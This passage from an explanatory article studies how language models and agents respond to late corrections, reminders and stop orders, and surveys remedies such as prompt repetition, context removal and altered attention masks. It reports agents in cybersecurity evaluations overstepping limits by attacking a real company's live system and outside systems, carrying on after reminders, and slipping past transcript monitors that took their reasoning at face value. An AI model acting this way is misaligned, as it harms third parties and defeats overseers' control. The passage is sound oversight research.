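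The content of a late message can matter as much as its timing. When a single line in a tool result stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 no longer uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of these continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 already recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access wasn't permitted reduced the share of continuations in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. A warning therefore seems to work best when it contradicts the assumption that the agent's plan depends on.

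### Reminders during a run

Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The researchers inserted it as a user message shortly before Mythos 5 took harmful actions, and varied how many of the model's own turns came after it:

| Turns between the reminder and the test | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
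| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. It found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Distance in the text alone can't easily explain the result, since three turns are a tiny part of a run of almost 1,900 actions. The result more closely resembles the finding that a pattern in a model's own replies can override an earlier instruction.

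The figures probably don't measure how fast a reminder wears off in a live agent, because the turns after the reminder appear to come from the original run, which had no reminder. If so, the edited transcript shows an agent that read the rule and carried on anyway, which is itself a reason to continue. A live agent would usually have stopped at the first turn. The practical concern is the 10% of cases where it wouldn't, because an agent that disregards a reminder once may be much less likely to obey it later.

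### Models that read transcripts

Agents now produce far more text than people can read, so developers use other models to review it. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Delivery isn't an issue here because the reviewing model receives the whole transcript at once. But the causal mask still applies, so the model's hidden states for step 12 can't reflect anything that first appears at step 40.

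A reviewer can also adopt the agent's mistaken view of its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the whole episode as a simulation.

People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had kept referring to a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. People can reread earlier pages, so the causal mask can't be the only reason a misleading account persists despite contrary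 evidence.

The test with isolated tool results suggests a partial remedy in which a second reviewer judges the results without the agent's commentary. Anthropic used this method to study two of the incidents, not to monitor agents. Its drawback is that a reviewer who sees one result at a time will miss an approval that appears elsewhere in the transcript.

It is less clear whether the question should come before or after the transcript. Ok and Lee's models answered questions about a passage more accurately when the question came last, which favours putting it after the transcript. But a reviewing model often has to compare many steps with a list of rules, and if the rules come first, its hidden states at each step can already encode a possible violation. Giving the rules both before and after the transcript could provide both benefits, since repeating the options after a passage recovered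 part of the lost accuracy. This is an extrapolation from small models that answered short exam questions without reasoning, and strong reasoning models may be much less sensitive to the order.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 during its attack whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The second question was rather leading, so some of the change may be deference, but the result still suggests that a reviewer should have to cite the approval it relies on. Both questions were about the model's own actions, and an independent reviewer might respond differently.

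### Late approvals, reversals and admissions

A late disclosure should change the verdict on an earlier step only in some cases. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records at step 12. If step 40 reveals that the customer had requested this the day before, the deletion was authorized all along. If the customer agrees to it only at step 40, the agent acted without permission, even though nobody objects any more. If the agent restores the records from a backup, it repairs the damage, but its decision to delete them was just as bad. A disclosure can also make the verdict harsher. If an agent admits at step 40 that it made up the test results it reported at step 12, that report should be judged a serious violation, although it had looked harmless.

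The closest evidence comes from logs in which a later line confirms a pending operation. In one example from *When Context Changes*, line 876 lists a transfer of parcels as pending and line 1007 confirms it, but Claude Opus 4.8 then names the wrong parcel for one of the slots. The model's overall results on such logs gave some evidence of difficulty with late confirmations, but not enough to establish it. A late approval in a transcript has a similar structure, but the reviewer must judge whether an action was acceptable rather than track a parcel.

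A reviewer could also overreact to a late disclosure. When a message withdrew one piece of evidence, Park and colleagues' models often abandoned conclusions that other evidence still supported. By analogy, a reviewer might clear an agent of everything because the user approved one step, or condemn a whole run because the agent admitted one error. A useful test would include disclosures that should change the verdict and similar ones that should not.

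### Stopping an agent from outside

A hard stop avoids these difficulties because a model can't act on its own. It only writes requests for tools, which the program carries out. Once the program stops calling the model and running its requests, the agent takes no further steps, whatever the model has understood. The stop order only has to reach the program, so acceptance, selection and revision no longer matter.

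OpenClaw's stop phrases work this way even though users type them into an ordinary chat. The program checks each message against a list of phrases and, if it finds a match, ends the run without calling the model. But "please stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so that message goes to the model. OpenClaw's developers deliberately kept the matching strict when they extended the list. Looser matching could end a run whenever a user wrote something like "stop the newsletter". A stop button or the command "/stop" avoids the ambiguity.

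The same distinction applies to permissions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a message that steers an active run doesn't change what the run is allowed to do. Telling the agent that it may no longer send emails therefore leaves the email tool available. If an operator instead removes the permission in the software, the program checks for it before later actions and blocks attempts to send emails, even if the model still treats the old permission as valid.

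External controls also have limits. Stopping an agent can't recall an email it has sent, and may not end a script it has already started on another computer. OpenClaw's "/stop" also ends any agents that the run has launched, according to OpenClaw's record of the code change, but other programs may not do this. Controls that use a model to decide what to block still depend on that model's judgement. Anthropic found that the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Cutting off the network doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended.

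An agent may also need a way to stop itself. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried seven more times and attacked outside systems between attempts. In a replay of another incident, Anthropic told an internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of discovering its target had gone offline.

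## What makes late information take effect?

A corrected date or a changed request takes effect only if the model processes it, whereas a stop button works even if the model never reads the order to stop. The three main ways to help the model use late information are to have it read the text again, remove what is outdated, or change how attention works.

### Reading the prompt twice

Repeating the whole prompt works on the same principle as repeating the options after a passage, because the second copy comes after the whole of the first. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, the hidden states of token $i$ in the two copies are

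$$h_i=F(x_1,\dots,x_i),\qquad h_{n+i}=F(x_1,\dots,x_n,x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

In the second copy, the state of "Thursday" can therefore encode that a correction has moved the meeting. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes repeating the input as a way to make a causal model work as if it read in both directions.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) ran ten tests on each of seven widely used models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly raised accuracy in 47 of the 70 cases and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four such gains. The gains were larger when a prompt gave the answer options before the question. In a test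 designed to show the effect, models had to give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated text.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 cases, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. Reasoning models often begin by restating parts of the request, as *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) also observes, which gives them a partial second copy. The leading models of late 2026 therefore probably gain less from repetition.

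Repeating only the question helps much less than repeating the whole prompt. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, gave five models the question one, three or five times and found no significant effect on three reading tests. In their main format the question came after the passage, so its tokens could already attend to the whole passage, and extra copies did not change the passage's states. Repeating the whole prompt adds a second copy of the passage after the question, and the states of that copy can reflect the question.

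This can't be the full explanation, because another of their formats put the question both before and after the passage and did no better. On HotPotQA, one of the tests, the models scored 51% to 63% in either format, so they had room to improve. Perhaps putting the passage before the question is already a good order. Leviathan and colleagues found larger gains when the options came first, which fits this idea.

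Neither study included corrected statements. Repetition copies the old value along with the new one, so if one day appears four times as often as the other, it still does afterwards. Repetition would help only if the second copies of "Thursday" contained information that the date is outdated, and the model used that information.

A second copy also doubles the key-value cache and quadruples the attention computation needed to process the prompt. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this overhead by repeating only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. It kept most of the benefit of full repetition with 59.4% of the cache, which is about a fifth more than the original prompt needs.

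### Removing the outdated text

A program can delete a sentence containing an outdated date instead of adding a correction. If the model then reprocesses the text that followed, none of its representations of the remaining context depend on the old date.

*KVEraser* (2026) explains that when a program deletes a passage from the cache, the earlier entries remain valid, but the later ones still carry the passage's influence. In most of the models Ding tested, the old date reached the answer mainly through later words, so deleting only the entries for "Thursday" might change little. In a 50,000-token conversation, removing a sentence near token 1,000 exactly requires reprocessing about 49,000 tokens, while adding a 20-token correction at the end requires processing only 20. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) seeks a compromise by recomputing only some of the later entries.

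Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared removal with appended messages in seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, and Shnaidman then tried to undo the effect. Testing each model on two sets of questions gave 14 combinations of model and question set. Shnaidman counted a combination as restored if accuracy and four other measures returned almost to their levels without the pressure.

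| Attempted repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the earlier claim | 2 of 14 |
| User says the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns about the claim | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| Factual record of the task replaces the conversation | 12 of 14 |
| Program removes the conversation | 14 of 14 |

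The result in the last row was almost certain in advance, since removing the conversation leaves nearly the same prompt as the one used for comparison. Removing only part of the conversation is more informative. In five combinations where the pressure had a strong lasting effect, keeping the full conversation in context made the wrong answer's probability 0.46 higher than normal. The probability was still 0.28 higher than normal after the program had removed all but the mildest pressure, and it returned to normal only when the program removed that as well.

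These results probably make ordinary corrections look worse than they are. The user withdrew the wrong answer without giving the right one, whereas an ordinary correction such as "the meeting is on Monday" supplies a replacement. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added trusted evidence, accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the user only asked the model to ignore the claim. The evidence came from the test's own answers, which made the task very easy, but the result shows that later text can override earlier text that is still in the conversation. The conversations also contained the model's replies to the pressure, and Shnaidman couldn't separate their influence from that of the user's messages.

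### When removal does harm

An agent's failed action differs from a superseded fact because it remains true that the agent tried it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied what 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters did after a tool call failed. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary fault, change it if the error named a wrong value, or stop and tell the user if permission was missing. They gave the models a note describing the failure and what to do about it, placed either in the user's earlier message or in a new one. They also either kept the failed call in the context or removed it.

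Models did better when the failed call was kept and the note came in a new user message than when the call was removed and the note was added to the earlier message. The difference was 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and 5.3 in the larger ones, and two Llama models account for nearly all of it. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases without any note, in 2% when the call was removed and the note was in the earlier message, and in 100% when the call was kept and the note came in a new message. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases even when "Do not call any tool again" was added to the earlier message, but in 59 when a new message followed the failed call.

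Much of the benefit therefore came from the note's position. When the note came in a new message whether or not the failed call was removed, removing the call lowered accuracy by 3.8 points in the smaller models and 1.9 in the larger ones, which Woo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. On histories from real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B chose the right next action 57.8% of the time with the failed call in context and 45.6% without it. A similar test with another Qwen model found no significant difference. The case for removing earlier text is strongest when the text is no longer true, and much weaker when it records what went wrong.

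Removing the wrong information can also make a task take longer. Morosini and colleagues, whose method Loci estimates which of an assistant's interpretations caused a failure, tested this in a guessing game like Twenty Questions. After a wrong guess, the assistant needed an average of 64 further interactions if it started over, 30 if it always removed suspect interpretations without asking, 12 if it checked each one with the user, and 10 if it removed only the most suspect and checked the doubtful ones. With 200 bird species to choose from, the averages were 428, 217, 22 and 21, respectively. But in dialogues about services such as hotels, removing without asking needed the fewest interactions, probably because one simple question could recover a lost detail.

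Models have difficulty finding their own mistakes. Loci shortened the average recovery by 41% compared with having Llama-3.1-8B diagnose its own failed conversations. Even so, in the game's hardest setting, Loci's top suspect was a real error in only 74.4% of failed conversations.

### Keeping the original record

In a survey reported in *Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026), 16 of 17 participants said they usually correct a model by sending a follow-up message, and only six said they edit the earlier one. Barry and Hines built a chat program with an editing mode. If a user who has asked about Ireland's economy writes "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland", a model rewrites the whole conversation as if the question had been about Iceland from the start. In three sample conversations, an average of 71% of the tokens in the ordinary versions were obsolete, while the rewritten versions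 contained no obsolete tokens.

Participants preferred the editing mode, but the study didn't test whether it made later answers more accurate. Some noticed that the rewriting had lost useful information and wanted to see earlier versions. Barry and Hines warn that editable conversations make it harder to tell why a model's behaviour changed and may be unsuitable for legal or audit records. They would also make agents harder to oversee, because a reviewer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file needs the text the agent had read at the time, including anything that later turned out to be wrong.

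A program can avoid some of this by keeping two versions of the conversation. Anthropic's documentation page *Context editing* describes a service that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude, while the developer's program keeps the full history. An auditor would still need a log of what the service cleared and when. Developers who edit earlier turns themselves can invalidate the stored reasoning in all of Claude's later replies.

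### Attention in both directions within a message

A different approach is to relax the causal mask where the model doesn't need it. Katz and colleagues divide the input into segments, such as the system prompt and the user's message, and let each token attend to everything in its own segment. If $S(i)$ is the segment of token $i$, the mask for the input becomes

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } i\ge j \text{ or } S(i)=S(j)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

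The model still writes its answer with the ordinary causal mask. If a user pastes in both sentences about the meeting at once, "Thursday" can now attend to "Monday", so its state can reflect the correction. But if the correction arrives in a separate message, the two words are in different segments, and "Thursday" still can't attend to "Monday". The method therefore doesn't help with most late corrections in a conversation.

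Katz and colleagues fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 170,000 examples, once with each mask. Average accuracy on eight sets of commonsense questions was 0.8 to 6.0 points higher with the segment mask than with the causal mask. The largest gain, in Qwen2.5-3B, shrank to 0.9 points when they trained more of the model's weights. Four of the seven models did worse with the segment mask on HellaSwag, which has the longest prompts. The models need the fine-tuning, since two Llama models trained with the causal mask scored 0% and 5.5% when the researchers switched masks without further fine-tuning.

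Other results on letting a model attend in both directions within the prompt are mixed. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports that most models trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words gained more than one point from it without further training. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), a model that plans chemical syntheses gained nothing overall.

### Keys that change as the text continues

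CASTLE, the attention mechanism proposed by Song and colleagues, can respond to a correction in a later message. Each token has an ordinary key, which never changes, and a second "lookahead" key, which does. It works as follows:

1. When token $s$ is the latest token, its lookahead key $u_s$ is zero.
2. When a new token $t$ arrives, the model updates the lookahead key of every earlier token. It uses a separate set of queries, keys and values, marked here with hats, and a function $\sigma$ that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

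$$u_s^{t}=u_s^{t-1}+\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat q_s\cdot\hat k_t}{\sqrt d}\right)\hat v_t$$

3. The current query $q_t$ is compared with both keys, giving an ordinary score $a_{ts}=q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d$ and a lookahead score $b_{ts}=q_t\cdot u_s^t/\sqrt d$.
4. The model combines the two scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ts}\propto\exp\bigl(a_{ts}-b_{ts}\,\sigma(b_{ts})\bigr)$$

5. It uses these weights to mix the ordinary values, which stay fixed.

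Suppose "Thursday" and "Monday" have equal ordinary scores, so each gets half of the attention they share. If the correction gives "Thursday" a lookahead score of 3 and "Monday" a score of 0, Thursday's share falls to about 5%. The formula can lower a token's score by any amount but can raise it by no more than about 0.28, so it mainly turns attention away from old text, as a retraction requires. However, "Thursday" keeps its old value vector and hidden state, so the mechanism can help select which tokens get attention but doesn't revise any conclusion the model has already computed.

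Song and colleagues trained models of 0.16 to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens. CASTLE lowered the average surprisal on new text by 0.006 nats per token in the smallest model and 0.035 in the largest. The largest model's average accuracy on eight general tests rose from 50.0% to 51.8% with five examples in the prompt, and from 50.3% to 50.7% with none. Garden-path sentences were part of the motivation, but these tests don't measure how well models recover from them or apply corrections. The models are also much smaller than those behind current assistants.

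### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, such as Dream, write by filling in hidden tokens, usually with attention in both directions. This lets the model's representation of "Thursday" reflect a correction that comes after it. Consistent with this, Dream does equally well whether a passage comes before or after the options. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) also reports that diffusion models stayed accurate when they had to give the answer before the reasoning, while causal models did much worse.

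Some versions give up part of this advantage. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) adapts a causal model and keeps the causal mask within the prompt, so a correction at the end of the prompt can't change the states of earlier tokens. *Prefilling-dLLM* (2026) computes the prompt's states once and reuses them to save time. Its measurements of Dream show that attention to the prompt falls quickly with distance, so a correction's position can still matter.

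A diffusion model may also be unable to correct tokens it has already written. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) reports that standard versions that fill in hidden tokens have no explicit way to do this. Newer methods, including one in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), let a model revise selected tokens while it continues to write. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, also found the reversal curse in diffusion models.

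Tests of how diffusion models respond to changed requests or orders to stop are hard to find, so it's unclear whether these models handle late corrections better than causal models do.

### Remedies and the failures they address

The table matches each remedy to the points where a late message can fail: delivery, acceptance, selection and revision. Many of the results come from small models or artificial tasks, and the figures aren't comparable between rows.

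| Remedy | Point of failure | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering an agent during its run | Delivery | Product documentation only | Tools already running finish first |
| Stop command or removed permission | All four, by bypassing the model | OpenClaw's program ends the run itself | Can't undo completed actions |
| Sentence confirming that an update is genuine | Acceptance | Wu and colleagues: removed the loss on two sets of easier mathematics problems | Could make a false update convincing |
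| Trusted evidence | Acceptance, selection | Shnaidman: 92.9% accuracy, against 36.8% after a request to ignore the claim | Someone has to find and verify it |
| Repeating the options or the prompt | Selection | Ok and Lee: 8.2 points; Leviathan and colleagues: gains in 47 of 70 cases | Longer prompts, little gain with reasoning |
| Restating the current value | Selection | Guo and colleagues: 65–99% correct, up from 5–47% | Someone has to know the current value |
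| Redirecting attention | Selection | Guo and colleagues: 42–95% correct on the same dialogues | Also needs access to the model's internals |
| Written reasoning | Selection, revision | Park and colleagues: 80.1%, up from 56.4%, when the answer should change | More time and tokens |
| List of current requirements | Selection, revision | Zhang and colleagues: 0.467, up from 0.367, but no clear gain over a plain recap | Extra model calls |
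| Training on changed requests | Selection, revision | Tack and colleagues: 76%, up from 64%, in a small model | Training, tested mainly on mathematics |
| New conversation with the full request | Selection, revision | Laban and colleagues: 90.9%, against 76.6% for a final recap | Loses other useful context |
| Removing outdated text | Selection, revision | Shnaidman: 14 of 14 combinations restored, against 2 of 14 for a retraction | Lost evidence and audit trail, recomputation |
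| Finding and repairing a misread turn | Revision | Morosini and colleagues: 46–79% fewer additional turns | Needs a limited set of possible answers |
| Segment-based mask | Selection, within one message | Katz and colleagues: 0.8–6.0 points on general questions | Fine-tuning, no help across messages |
| Lookahead keys | Selection | Song and colleagues: small general gains, up to 1.3 billion parameters | Training from scratch |
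| Diffusion model | Selection | Ok and Lee: almost no order effect in Dream | A different kind of model, little evidence on corrections |
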